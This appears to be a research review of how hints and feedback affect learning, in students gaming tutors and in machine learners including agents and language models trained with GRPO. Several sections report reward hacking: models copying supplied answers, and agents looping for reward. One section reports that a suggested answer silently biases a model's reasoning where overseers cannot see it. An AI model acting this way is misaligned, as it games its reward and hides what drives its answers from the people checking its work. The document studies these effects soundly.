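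In the experiment, 51 students used the tutor with Scooter and 51 used it without. Of these, 39 with Scooter and 34 without took both tests. Each group used the tutor for 80 minutes, in different weeks. Observers saw 18% of students gaming with Scooter and 33% without, a difference that was only marginally significant. The students who gamed did so about as often in both groups, and those with Scooter did not game less after it had responded to them. Koedinger and colleagues think that Scooter's presence alone may have discouraged some students. Baker notes that when a teacher tells students to stop gaming, they typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away, whereas Scooter stayed on the screen.

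The extra exercises are the most promising part of the experiment. The third of students who received the most exercises started behind their classmates and caught up by the final test. In the group without Scooter, students who did the most harmful gaming also started behind, but fell further back. Scooter's angry expressions had no such relationship with learning, and the students who received the most attention from Scooter generally disliked it.

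But the group with Scooter did not learn more overall than the group without it. Koedinger and colleagues, who include Baker, report this result, although Vanacore and colleagues say that Scooter improved learning compared with a control group. The favourable result compares students within the Scooter group, who got the exercises by gaming successfully, not by random assignment. Those who received many may therefore have differed from the heavy gamers in the other group. To test the exercises properly, researchers would have to detect gaming in all students and give the exercises to a random half of the gamers.

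Koedinger and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an overall effect. Students who stopped gaming may have switched to other ineffective strategies, or gaming may not directly cause poor learning. They also suggest that the exercises may have worked because students saw the same idea in two different forms. If so, the exercises might be just as helpful to students who never game.

ProgressTips, a program by Arroyo and co-workers, had almost the opposite result from the Help Tutor. Between problems, it gave gaming students detailed messages about better ways of working. Students learned more and liked the tutor better, but they switched to other forms of gaming instead of gaming less. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that students tolerated ProgressTips better than Scooter because its messages came only after a problem was over.

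The results for ProgressTips and the Help Tutor show that the amount of gaming is a poor measure of whether a remedy works. The Help Tutor looks better if researchers count only gaming or hint use, but ProgressTips looks better if they test only knowledge of the subject.

### Removing immediate help, or turning the lesson into a game

Designers can also remove the features that students exploit. Vanacore and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in which 779 students worked on the same 218 algebra problems over nine half-hour sessions. One group could ask for three hints on each problem, the last of which gave the solution, and could keep entering answers until one was right. The other group could enter only one answer per problem and got feedback and hints only after finishing the whole set, which prevented them from clicking through hints or guessing repeatedly.

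To find out whether gamers benefit from the delay, the researchers had to identify them in the delayed group, where students had no opportunity to game. They used the group with immediate help to work out how gaming related to earlier test scores, attitudes to mathematics and other characteristics. From this, they estimated how much each student in the delayed group would have gamed with immediate help.

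Immediate help raised final scores by an estimated 0.18 standard deviations for the quarter of students least prone to gaming. The estimated benefit was 0.09 and 0.03 for the two middle quarters and −0.02 for the quarter most prone to gaming. The estimated probability that the benefit shrinks as the tendency to game rises is 93%. Because −0.02 is practically zero, the evidence that gamers gain little from immediate help is much stronger than the evidence that it harms them. Gamers also remained well behind the other students when help was delayed.

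The pattern may have more to do with students' weakness in mathematics than with gaming. Low scores on the state mathematics test were one of the strongest predictors of gaming. The analysis allowed the effect of immediate help to vary with students' tendency to game, but not separately with their earlier scores. If hints are less useful to students who know less, the same pattern would appear even if gaming did no harm.

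A wider analysis of the same trial, with 1,976 students, found a similar result for delayed help, but only an estimated 5% or so of students were prone enough to gaming to benefit from the delay. Removing immediate help for everyone would therefore slightly disadvantage most students to help a few. Vanacore and colleagues suggest withdrawing it only while a student is gaming, but they warn that this could frustrate students, and the trial did not test it.

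The wider analysis also covered two game-like algebra programs. In DragonBox, students free a dragon from a box by isolating the box on one side of an equation, and numbers and ordinary symbols appear only gradually. Average students scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher with DragonBox than with immediate help, and the benefit did not clearly depend on how prone they were to gaming the system. In From Here to There!, students drag symbols to turn one expression into another in as few steps as possible. It made almost no difference to average students and probably did some harm to those prone to gaming the system.

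One possible reason is that From Here to There! has more abstract goals and leaves students to work out how it scores them. This would fit the earlier finding that students game more when a lesson is abstract or unclear. But the two programs differ in many other ways, and the analysis did not measure gaming in either.

Huang and colleagues cite a different experiment, in which less gaming of the system statistically accounted for all of the extra learning from an educational game. This supports the idea that a better-designed lesson can improve learning by giving students less reason to game the system, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the experimenters controlled which program students used, not how much they gamed it. The educational game could have made students more interested, which could have both increased their learning and reduced their gaming of the system.

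## Studies of people and programs teaching a machine learner

Researchers have also run lessons in which a person or another program teaches a machine. These lessons make it easier to tell which effects of help depend on the learner being human.

### What human tutors do well and badly

VanLehn, in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* (2019), reviewed studies of one-to-one tutoring for researchers who wanted people to teach robots and software. Human tutors are very good at noticing errors. In one study they responded to every error, and in another to 95% of the errors that students did not catch themselves. But they often responded indirectly, and in a third study they openly acknowledged only 24% of errors. They preferred to pause or ask a question, which saves students embarrassment and lets them practice correcting themselves.

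Indirect feedback may not work on a machine. If a tutor looks at the third line of the faulty solution to the quartic and asks, "What does the right-hand side equal?", many students will guess that something is wrong. A program that learns only from explicit marks would learn nothing from the question.

Tutors usually know which ideas a student has not mastered, but they are much worse at working out why the student went wrong, and they rarely ask questions that could reveal a misconception. In one experiment, tutors taught more effectively after receiving a list of the ideas their students were missing. In another, tutors who received detailed descriptions of their students' misconceptions mostly taught as before and got no better results. When a student makes an error, tutors typically just teach the correct method again, which seems to be enough for most students.

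Inexperienced tutors also explain and prompt too much, sometimes giving a hint before the student has tried the step. Too much prompting leads students to make fewer errors but learn less. An overseer that judges its help by how few mistakes the learner makes during training could therefore give too much.

VanLehn concludes that a machine learner can rely on people to point out its errors but may have to find the causes itself, for example by inventing test cases. It should also be able to report accurately what it does not understand, which weaker students often cannot do. He cautions that the studies record what tutors usually do, not what they can do. An AI overseer might diagnose errors better than people do, but the experiment with misconceptions suggests that a diagnosis helps little unless the overseer also knows how to act on it.

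### A program that learned algebra from a tutor

Matsuda, Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *Why Tutored Problem Solving May be Better Than Example Study*, taught algebra to a program called SimStudent. It learns rules that specify which parts of an equation to look at, what condition must hold and what to do next. The researchers compared three ways of teaching it:

- **Tutored problem solving:** SimStudent tried every rule that seemed to apply to a step, and a commercial Cognitive Tutor marked each attempt right or wrong. If none was right, the tutor gave the bottom-out hint.
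- **Diligent learning:** SimStudent received correct solutions and learned from every step.
- **Example study:** SimStudent received correct solutions but learned only from steps that its existing rules could not reproduce.

The correct solutions came from the logs of high-school students. The researchers trained each version on 20 problems and tested it on ten, and repeated this with five sets of training problems. The score for a test step was the proportion of SimStudent's attempts that were correct, or zero if it had no correct attempt.

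The three versions improved equally over the first eight problems. After all 20, tutored problem solving scored 0.78, diligent learning 0.72 and example study 0.66. The tutored version learned the fewest rules, an average of 11.6 compared with 21.0 for diligent learning, and it more often failed to find any correct step. It scored highest because it applied its rules in the wrong place less often.

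The "wrong" marks were at least part of the reason for the tutored version's lead. The two versions that studied solutions sometimes skipped steps, choosing a new operation before finishing the last one, but the tutored version never did. When the researchers stopped the tutored version from storing its wrong attempts as examples of what not to do, it began to skip steps too. They did not report an overall score for this changed version, so the marks explain the difference in skipped steps but not necessarily the whole lead.

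All three versions continued to make valid but useless moves, such as subtracting 2x from both sides of 2x + 3 = 5, even though the tutor had marked such moves wrong. SimStudent could not work out the general condition that made them useless. Marking a move wrong may be enough when the learner can work out the reason, but an explanation may be more useful when it cannot.

SimStudent differs from a student in ways that probably favoured tutoring. It received feedback on every rule it could apply, whereas a student gets feedback on one attempt at a time, and it kept its examples throughout training. In the chemistry experiments by McLaren, Lim and Koedinger, students learned about the same amount when worked examples replaced some of their tutored problems. Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues say a simulated learner needs separate tests of how well it explains human learning and how useful it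 is for trying out teaching methods.

### What happens when people train agents with reward

A person can also teach a program by rewarding and punishing what it does. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues ran experiments in which people trained a virtual dog to walk along a garden path to a house. The path was a few squares long, and the feedback ranged from a mild shock to a few treats.

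In the first experiment, 39 people judged single moves by 24 dogs. Most rewarded moves along the path, but 36 of the 39 created at least one loop in which the rewards outweighed the punishments. For example, a dog could walk most of the way along the path, cut back through the flowerbeds and return to its starting point. The punishments for entering the flowerbeds were smaller than the rewards for the other moves, so the loop gave a net reward of 1.20 on average, compared with 1 for the largest treat. A dog that maximised its reward would go round the loop and put off entering the house, because entering ended the session.

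Ho and colleagues argue that people use reward to communicate. A reward means "that was the right move", and the trainer expects the learner to work out the whole task from such messages. To test this, they had 540 people train programs that learned during the training. Some programs maximised reward, while others used it as evidence about what the trainer wanted. All learned to stay on the path, but the reward maximisers were much less likely to finish the task. Among the reward maximisers, those that planned ahead generally did worse than those that learned by trial and error.

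The trainers did not solve the problem by changing their rewards. They gave the reward-maximising programs at least as much for moves along the path as they gave the other programs. The task was teachable, since a simulated trainer succeeded with every program when it rewarded only reaching the house and punished going backwards or entering the garden. But the human trainers had only ten short sessions to discover what was going wrong, so practice or instruction might have improved their results.

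Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), found similar loops using TAMER, their method for training agents, which are programs that choose actions. TAMER learns to predict how much reward a person would give for each action, then picks the action with the highest prediction, ignoring any reward that might come later. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose agents could barely play the game.

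This generosity causes trouble if the agent also counts future reward. Suppose a loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per move, and each reward counts for γ times as much as the one before. The loop is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 0.5 when γ is 0, about 1.7 when it is 0.7, and 50 when it is 0.99. When γ is 1, the value is infinite, so no finite reward for finishing could exceed it.

Knox and Stone tested this with reward predictions learned from 19 trainers, in a task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With γ at 1, all 19 sets of predictions led to the worst possible result. Those trainers had taught agents that ignored future reward, so in a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent live with γ fixed at one of five values. The higher γ was, the less often the agent reached its goal. The rewards given by 35 of the 42 people contained a loop that an agent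 could repeat for a net gain in reward.

Ignoring future reward avoids the loops, but the trainer then has to know which action is right in every situation, and the agent cannot find a better route than the trainer's. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, instead had the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off its reward. This reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. However, the loops caused difficulties again when the agent mostly updated its estimates for nearby situations, as it might have to in a larger task.

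The shaping theorem provides a third solution, which is to reward progress and give an equal penalty for going back, so that the learner gains no net reward from going in a loop. People do not seem to give rewards this way naturally, so an overseer who collects their judgements would have to convert them into this form.

### When to use a limited amount of advice

Overseers have to choose which mistakes to correct if they cannot correct them all. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied this choice with one agent teaching another to play Pac-Man. The teacher could tell the learner which way to move 1,000 times, about half the number of moves in one good game, while the learner trained for 1,000 games. They compared four ways to use the advice:

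- **Early:** on the learner's first 1,000 moves.
- **Important situations:** only where the teacher estimated a large difference in eventual score between the best and worst moves.
- **Mistakes:** only in important situations where the learner announced a wrong move before making it.
- **Predicted mistakes:** as above, but the teacher had to predict the learner's move.

Every few games, the researchers tested the learner without advice, so its scores measure what it could do alone. Correcting announced mistakes worked best or tied for best in each Pac-Man comparison. Advice in important situations usually beat early advice. In one comparison, early advice was no better than none, while the same amount of advice given on mistakes clearly sped up learning. These results fit the way Andes responds to errors instead of advising on every step.

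The best timing also depended on the learner. Agents with a simpler strategy to learn benefited most from advice in roughly the first ten games, while agents capable of higher scores did best when the teacher spread its corrections over about 100 games.

A weaker teacher could still help a stronger learner. In one comparison, the teacher averaged about 2,600 points and the learner could eventually reach about 3,800. The learner improved faster when the teacher corrected its mistakes, and it eventually outplayed the teacher. Early advice made no detectable difference. If this holds for language models, an overseer less capable than the model should be especially selective about when it intervenes.

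These results concern the speed of learning, since Torrey and Taylor did not expect advice to change the learner's final performance. They tried ten definitions of an important situation and reported the best one for each pair of agents, which gave the selective methods an advantage over early advice. In a second task, the hill-climbing car, the advantages of selective advice were small.

Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* that selective advice requires the teacher to watch constantly, which is tiring for a person. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent's consistency, as well as its average score, helps predict whether it will give good advice.

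### Does evidence about students apply to models?

The argument for applying research on students to models can be set out in four steps:

1. The help that students get during practice affects what they can later do alone.
2. It does so by changing what they practise and what they find out about their mistakes.
3. Models in training also learn from practice and from information about their mistakes.
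4. Similar help should therefore have similar effects on models.

The experiments that withdrew help support the first step, although the help was sometimes beneficial and sometimes harmful. SimStudent and the Pac-Man agents support the third step, but only for machines much simpler than language models. The second step is the weakest because help also affects students' effort, mood and memory, and a finding that depends on those effects may not apply to a model.

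Motivation and fatigue are the most obvious differences between human and machine learners. VanLehn considers engagement arguably the most important factor in whether students succeed in class, but nothing in GRPO corresponds to boredom, tiredness or embarrassment. An overseer therefore does not need to be tactful about errors, and Kluger and DeNisi's warning about feedback that draws attention to the person probably does not apply. The part of the loss in Liu and colleagues' first experiment that came from people skipping problems probably does not apply either.

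The case for feedback on each step holds despite this difference, because it depends on the number of places where an error could be. SimStudent, which has no motivation to maintain, also benefited from such feedback. The finding about excessive prompting probably holds too, because a learner that never makes an error never finds out which of its methods are wrong.

A failed attempt uses a student's time and patience, but when the learner is a model, it uses the trainer's computing power. Pavlik and Koedinger describe the numbers in the assistance formula as specific to the instructional context, so an overseer would have to measure them again for models.

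Memory is a more serious difference between students and models. A student who reads the hint "try t = x²" may remember it days later, but a model trained with GRPO keeps no such record of the hint, so what it learned may not carry over to a prompt without one.

Simpler agents can also fail to retain advice. Torrey and Taylor found that advice helped much less when an agent started with high estimates for untried moves, because it explored those before repeating the advised one. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, observe that an agent may not master an advised action after performing it once. Their agents learned better when they could reuse old advice.

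Students who spent longer on a bottom-out hint tended to learn more, but this may not carry over to a model trained with GRPO, which learns from what it writes rather than from the hint it reads. Schedules based on how fast people forget are little use for a model with fixed weights. The case for fading hints is stronger for models than for students, because a model that always practises with hints gets no direct training on the unaided task.

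Models also repeat tasks far more often than students do, and extra rollouts can sometimes replace a hint, so the argument that help saves time is weaker for models. Fading should still be useful despite this difference too, because VanLehn attributes its value to changes in a learner's needs with practice, and a model's success rate also changes over training.

More repetition gives a learner more chances to find a flaw in its feedback. In Knox and Stone's hill-climbing task, agents that gave future reward full weight often did well at first, then quickly fell to the worst possible score. A student in a forty-minute lesson might never find a similar flaw. Research on students who game tutors is therefore still relevant, but may understate the risk for models.

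The remaining difference is whether the learner treats reward as a goal or as information. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people interpret punishment as a message. The people studied expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveyed the same message. A student can likewise take a red mark as a reason to look for an error, and may care more about understanding the algebra than about getting a green mark.

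GRPO makes higher-scoring rollouts more probable, whatever the overseer meant by the score, so the model is in much the same position as the dog that maximises treats. Findings that depend on a student understanding what the tutor meant are therefore the least likely to carry over when the feedback is a number. They may apply better when the overseer gives feedback in words, which the model can use in its next attempt.

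Gaming carries over most directly from students to models, because a student who guesses until the entry turns green also treats the mark as the goal. People usually mean their judgements of single steps as comments on those steps, so an overseer who collects them should be wary of adding them up into a total for the model to maximise.

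## Training experiments on how much of the answer a hint should reveal

Several research teams have trained models with different kinds of hints to find out how much of the solution a hint should reveal. Unless otherwise noted, the scores below come from unaided tests after training.

### From a general cue to the answer itself

Chen and colleagues trained three small models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), OctoThinker (3 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion), on about 8,300 mathematics and science questions. When all eight rollouts on a question failed, the model tried again with eight new prompts, seven of which included a hint. Leaving the hint out of the eighth made it less likely that every new rollout would succeed.

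One of their examples asks what percentage of the balls handed out at a school match are yellow. There are 288 yellow balls out of 2,007, so the answer is 14.35%. The four kinds of hint for this question are:

- **Abstract cue:** find the number of yellow balls, divide it by the number of all the balls and multiply by 100.
- **Partial steps:** the first quarter of a solution, which sets up the fraction and works out the 288.
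- **Explanation:** the whole calculation, ending in 14.35%.
- **Answer:** 14.35%, with an instruction to treat it as a reference and reason independently.

Models trained with partial steps had slightly lower unaided accuracy than those trained with abstract cues. Accuracy was lower again with explanations, and much lower with the bare answer. Models that received the answer learned to output it without reasoning, which is reward hacking, even though their prompt included an instruction not to accept it blindly.

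The amount of information revealed cannot fully explain this order, because an explanation that ends in 14.35% contains the bare answer and more, yet it did less harm. Chen and colleagues also delivered the explanations differently, putting them in place of failed rollouts instead of adding them to the question. The bare answer may be worse because a model can use it to earn reward without writing any working, whereas a model that imitates an explanation at least practises the steps.

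Chen and colleagues used abstract cues for their main experiment. The model in training wrote some of the cues with access to the correct answer, and a stronger model, GPT-o4-mini, wrote others. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO without hints | With its own cues | With GPT-o4-mini's cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.87% | 37.49% | 39.31% |
| OctoThinker 3B | 42.63% | 44.38% | 45.67% |
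| Qwen3 4B | 79.31% | 80.10% | 80.68% |

The models' own cues therefore added 1.62, 1.75 and 0.79 points, and the stronger model's cues added up to 3.44. These gains are modest compared with the 22 points that GRPO alone added to Llama's score. The extra attempts do not explain the gains, because the comparison models trained for as many steps with sixteen rollouts per question. On seven harder mathematics benchmarks, the models' own cues added between 0.3 and 1.1 points, and GPT-o4-mini's cues did not improve Llama's score.

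Comparing the model's own cues with those from GPT-o4-mini complicates the conclusion that vaguer cues are better. In one problem, a line has to cut a chord of limited length from a circle. The model's own cue was to relate the chord's length to the line's distance from the centre, while GPT-o4-mini's cue gave the formulas for both. GPT-o4-mini, the stronger model, wrote the more specific cues, and its cues produced better results on average. A small model may not know a formula, or may not recall it reliably, in which case a hint that only alludes to it is of little use.

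Hints may also bring new problems within a model's reach. Chen and colleagues measured the share of questions that Llama solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Llama solved more after training with its own cues than after GRPO, with 94.0% versus 86.4% on questions about dates and 69.7% versus 63.6% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. But GPQA is multiple choice, so a model that only varied its answers more would also do better on this measure.

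### How a supplied answer changes the reasoning

A model can use a supplied answer without openly copying it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and multiple-choice questions. They added a remark endorsing a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the remark made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested answer. For each, they picked one response in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the professor.

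Next they removed the remark from the prompt, gave the model the opening of its own biased reasoning, and had it continue 100 times from the end of each sentence. The more of that reasoning the model received, the more often it finished with the suggested answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the bias had entered the reasoning through many small choices, none so obviously wrong that the model went back and corrected it.

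The word "Wait", which this kind of model often writes before reconsidering a step, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the remark. If a correct answer has the same effect during training, the model will reconsider fewer steps in the rewarded rollouts, and GRPO will make that style of reasoning more likely. The model might then check its work less on questions that come without an answer. This remains a hypothesis, because Macar and colleagues did not train the model. They also chose cases in which the remark had worked and the model had not mentioned it, so their experiment is evidence of how the influence operates but provides little evidence of how common it is.

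Such reasoning looks normal to an overseer, and deleting rollouts that mention the hint would not remove it. Taking the answer out of the hint is safer. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses partial solutions as hints, after a second model rewrites each solution to stop before the final step. The researchers searched the rewritten solutions for the answer. Most matches were harmless, such as a number that already appeared in the problem, and only six solutions still revealed the answer. *H²R* (2026) changes the reward instead. It combines a reward for the correct answer with a bonus for the quality of the reasoning, which another model scores from 1 to 5, so an answer copied without good reasoning should earn less.

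### One idea or part of the solution

A hint that leaves out the answer can still name an idea or show some of the work. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* compares the two. Its hints are single sentences, ideally under twenty words, that state the insight a solver is most likely to miss. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote them after seeing each question and its answer. The main alternative was BREAD, which shows the model being trained the opening of a correct solution and adjusts the length of that opening until some rollouts succeed and others fail. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

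| Model | GRPO | Opening of a solution | One-sentence idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.0% | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.9% | 39.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 11.8% | 12.1% |

The one-sentence hints did better with all three models, though with Llama the difference was only 0.3 points. The researchers wrote their own version of BREAD because its code was not public, so a less careful implementation could explain some of the gap.

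A trainer who judged hints by the reward during training would have chosen the wrong kind. With hints that revealed part of the solution, rewards rose quickly while accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, stayed flat. Anyone who judged the chatbots in the Turkish schools by practice scores would have overrated them in a similar way.

The researchers attribute the problem to the update. The model writes its solution with the hint in the prompt, but their method then makes that solution more probable given the question alone, which ordinary training with hints does not do. When the solution relies heavily on the hint, much of the update falls outside GRPO's limit on how far probabilities can change and has no useful effect. The usable share of the update fell to about 0.2 for the methods that reveal solutions, but with one-sentence hints it stayed much closer to the level of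 GRPO without hints.

The full method also gives less weight to unstable updates, which raised the three averages to 33.8%, 42.9% and 12.8%. Its advantage was largest on level 5 of MATH-500, the hardest level, where it scored 66.4% and both GRPO and BREAD scored 58.2%, a difference of about eleven problems. BREAD was slightly ahead on the easiest problems, so showing part of a solution may do no harm when the solution is simple.

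Some of the benefit may come from trying again. In the paper's worked example, the model must find two whole numbers, a and b, such that exactly 2,009 positive integers cannot be written as a sum of multiples of them. Its first attempt uses the right formula but picks 42 and 99, which cannot be correct because they share a factor of 3. The hint only restates part of the problem, namely how many positive integers cannot be written that way. On the second attempt, the model lists every candidate pair and discards those with a common factor. The hint did not point to that error, so a second attempt without it might have gone just as well.

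### A hint-writer that pays for reliance

Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints for the first. When the first model failed a question eight times, the hint-writer read the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and wrote four possible hints. The first model tried the question eight times with each hint and trained on the best group of eight attempts. They trained one version of the hint-writer with their penalty on hint reliance and one without it. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

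| Model | Before training | GRPO | Hint-writer without penalty | Hint-writer with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% |

The penalty itself added 0.9 points for Llama, about a third of its total gain over GRPO, and 1.5 points for Qwen, about half of its gain. It also added 0.8 and 1.8 points on two benchmarks outside mathematics, which is modest evidence of transfer because all the training questions were mathematical.

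The comparison between the two hint-writers is more reliable than the comparison with GRPO, because Xia and colleagues took the GRPO scores from the paper on self-hinting. For their own models, they reported the best score from about ten saved versions and gave no margin of error, so a difference of 0.9 points could be partly luck. But all three penalty strengths they tried on Llama did better than no penalty. The whole procedure took 3.8 times as long per training step as GRPO for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen, and they did not test GRPO with the same computing time.

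As intended, the penalty made the hints shorter, with fewer mathematical expressions. In one question, a segment of length 1 slides along the x-axis, with a line running from each end to a fixed point, and the solver has to find the path of the point where the lines cross. The penalised writer suggested expressing the crossing point in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. The other writer used 108 words to set up coordinates, ask for the equation of each line and tell the model to find where they meet. About one attempt in eight succeeded with the short hint, and about three in eight with the long one. The penalised writer's hints led to fewer successes during training, in these examples at least, but the model trained with them was better afterwards.

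Its other published example is less reassuring. A trapezoid has parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14, and the question asks for the shorter diagonal. Drawing a line parallel to the side of length 10 cuts off a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10, where the 12 is 33 − 21. The cosine of the angle between the sides of 14 and 12 is then 5/7, so:

diagonal² = 14² + 33² − 2 × 14 × 33 × 5/7 = 625

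The shorter diagonal is 25. The penalised hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and an angle that gives "a result just above 25". It supplies the one length the solver had to work out and nearly the whole answer, but doesn't explain how the triangle leads to the diagonal. Xia and colleagues present it as an example of conceptual guidance. The longer hint, from the writer without the penalty, explains how to construct the triangle and find the angle, and would teach a student far more.

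The penalty can easily miss a leak like this because it averages reliance over the whole solution. If a hint raised the probability of "25" at the end of a 500-token solution from 1% to 50% and changed nothing else, the hint-writer would lose less than 3% of its reward. Xia and colleagues do not give the measured reliance of this hint, but the example shows that the penalty and their rule against revealing answers did not prevent a near-leak. A plain text search for the answer, as in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, would have flagged it.

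### Showing the opening of a solution

Some methods show the model part of a worked solution and still improve its unaided score. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, the hints become more revealing until one rollout succeeds. One example asks for every number base b above 9 in which 17 divides 97, that is, in which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Without a hint, a model may misread the notation and conclude that there are no such bases. The stronger hints steer it towards subtracting 9(b + 7) from 9b + 7, which leaves −56. The model must still work out that b + 7 divides 56, which gives the bases 21 and 49. With the same two models that Xia and colleagues used, this method scored 23.9% and 42.3%, close to the scores of their hint-writer without the penalty.

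*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the amount revealed more directly. For each question, a model made eight attempts without help and eight that began with the opening of a stronger model's solution. The opening was longer when more of the unaided attempts failed, up to a set maximum. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text, averaged over six benchmarks. The first score comes from one attempt in which the model always chose its most probable next token, and the second is the average of eight more varied attempts.

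| Maximum share of the solution shown | One attempt | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 57.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.2% |
| 40% | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| 60% | 56.2% | 57.2% |

Showing the model at most the first 20% of a solution worked best on both measures, and the benefit disappeared when the maximum was 60%. The model usually saw less than the maximum, because it saw only about the first 10% for a question it failed half the time. The solutions averaged 3,100 tokens, so 20% of an average solution is around 600 tokens, far more than a one-sentence hint.

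The 20% figure is not a general rule. For a text-only mathematics model, the researchers set the maximum at 40%, and the model scored 55.9%, compared with 50.0% for GRPO. One solution may reach its main idea in the first tenth and another in the last, so showing the same share of each can reveal very different amounts. On the quartic, the first line of a good solution would be t = x², which is most of the insight, while the first line of a solution that began by rearranging the equation would give away much less.

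The model treats these openings as the start of its own answer, unlike a hint in the prompt. The update makes some of that text more probable given the question alone, so the model can learn to write a good opening itself. The risk is that it learns mainly to complete other models' solutions. One version of the method compared hinted and unhinted attempts within a single GRPO group. The reward for hinted attempts kept rising while the reward for unhinted attempts collapsed, a clear case of the model becoming dependent on hints during training. Yet that version's reported final unaided score was 57.7%, above GRPO's 56.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a complete collapse.

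Even before any training, longer openings do not consistently improve results. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary 4-billion-parameter chat model progressively longer openings from a related reasoning model's solutions to competition problems. Once the chat model had solved a problem, it kept solving it with every longer opening on only 25–32% of the problems. On the rest, extra text sometimes turned a success into a failure. Fan and colleagues conclude that a few pivotal steps matter more than length and that later passages can distract the model.

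Some of this irregularity may be chance. If a model had a 90% chance of success at each of ten lengths and tried each length once, it would succeed at all ten only 35% of the time, even though no opening was worse than another. The experiment also measured only immediate help. Fan and colleagues used the results to train reasoning models to write shorter solutions, and did not test what a model keeps after training with hints of different lengths.

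Nearly all of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Zhang, Tan and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter model, where their method scored 68.1% and GRPO 66.7%. That gain of 1.4 points is similar to the 2.1 points at 7 billion, but they did not vary the length of the opening again at the larger size. A larger model may recognise an idea from a vaguer hint, or it may be better at earning reward from a leaked answer, so the best amount to reveal could be higher or lower.

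### Showing the whole solution

The most help a trainer can give is a complete demonstration. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that puts a stronger model's full solution among the model's own rollouts, so that each group of rollouts contains a success even if the model's own attempts all fail. At first the model mostly imitates the demonstrations, and its answers grow towards their length. Later, its own attempts become more important. The paper reports that LUFFY achieved higher training rewards and more varied output than reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

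Other teams have used LUFFY as a comparison, with very different results. The table gives average unaided scores on each team's main set of benchmarks.

| Reported by | Model | Demonstrations | GRPO | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | From DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 21.9% | 14.7% |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | From DeepSeek-R1 | 41.1% | 41.7% |
| *Don't Tell the Answer* | Qwen2.5 3B | Shortest of four from an ordinary chat model | 29.0% | 30.0% |
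| *Don't Tell the Answer* | Qwen2.5 7B | Shortest of four from an ordinary chat model | 39.9% | 40.8% |
| *Don't Tell the Answer* | Llama 3.1 8B | Shortest of four from an ordinary chat model | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| Zhang, Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | From reasoning models, 3,100 tokens on average | 56.5% | 44.3% |

Demonstrations lowered the smaller Llama model's score below the 17.8% it had before training, but slightly improved the larger one's. The source of the demonstrations seems to explain this better than model size does, because a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained from short demonstrations, while a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images lost 12 points from long ones. Xia and colleagues also suggest that DeepSeek-R1's solutions were too unlike anything the small Llama model would write. Some of the methods that Zhang, Tan and colleagues compared crashed during training,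 and for those they reported results from the last version saved before the crash. Some of the worst results may therefore reflect unstable training more than the effect of seeing a full solution.

Fan and colleagues have independent evidence that the source of a solution matters. They trained reasoning models directly on written solutions, without reinforcement learning. Training on a model's own solutions led to scores of 50.0% and 53.3% on two competition sets, while training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, led to 43.3% and 26.7%. Each set has only 30 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result fits the pattern in the table. An overseer who wants to show a model a full solution should therefore consider how closely it resembles the model's own work as well as whether it is correct.

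## Training experiments on when to give hints and when to withdraw them

Trainers have to decide when to give a hint as well as how much it should reveal. They can give hints only on questions the model fails, or give less help as training goes on.

### What a model loses when its hints disappear

QuestA (Li et al., 2025) puts part of a worked solution in the prompt. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* reports using QuestA to train two Qwen3 models, with the first half of each solution as the hint. Removing the hint lowered pass@8 on the training questions by 27.34 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10.83 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. The drops were smaller, at 21.33 and 8.13 points, when the models had made half of their training attempts without the hint.

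Pass@8 is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in eight attempts. It shows whether the model can find a correct solution, but not how reliably it does so.

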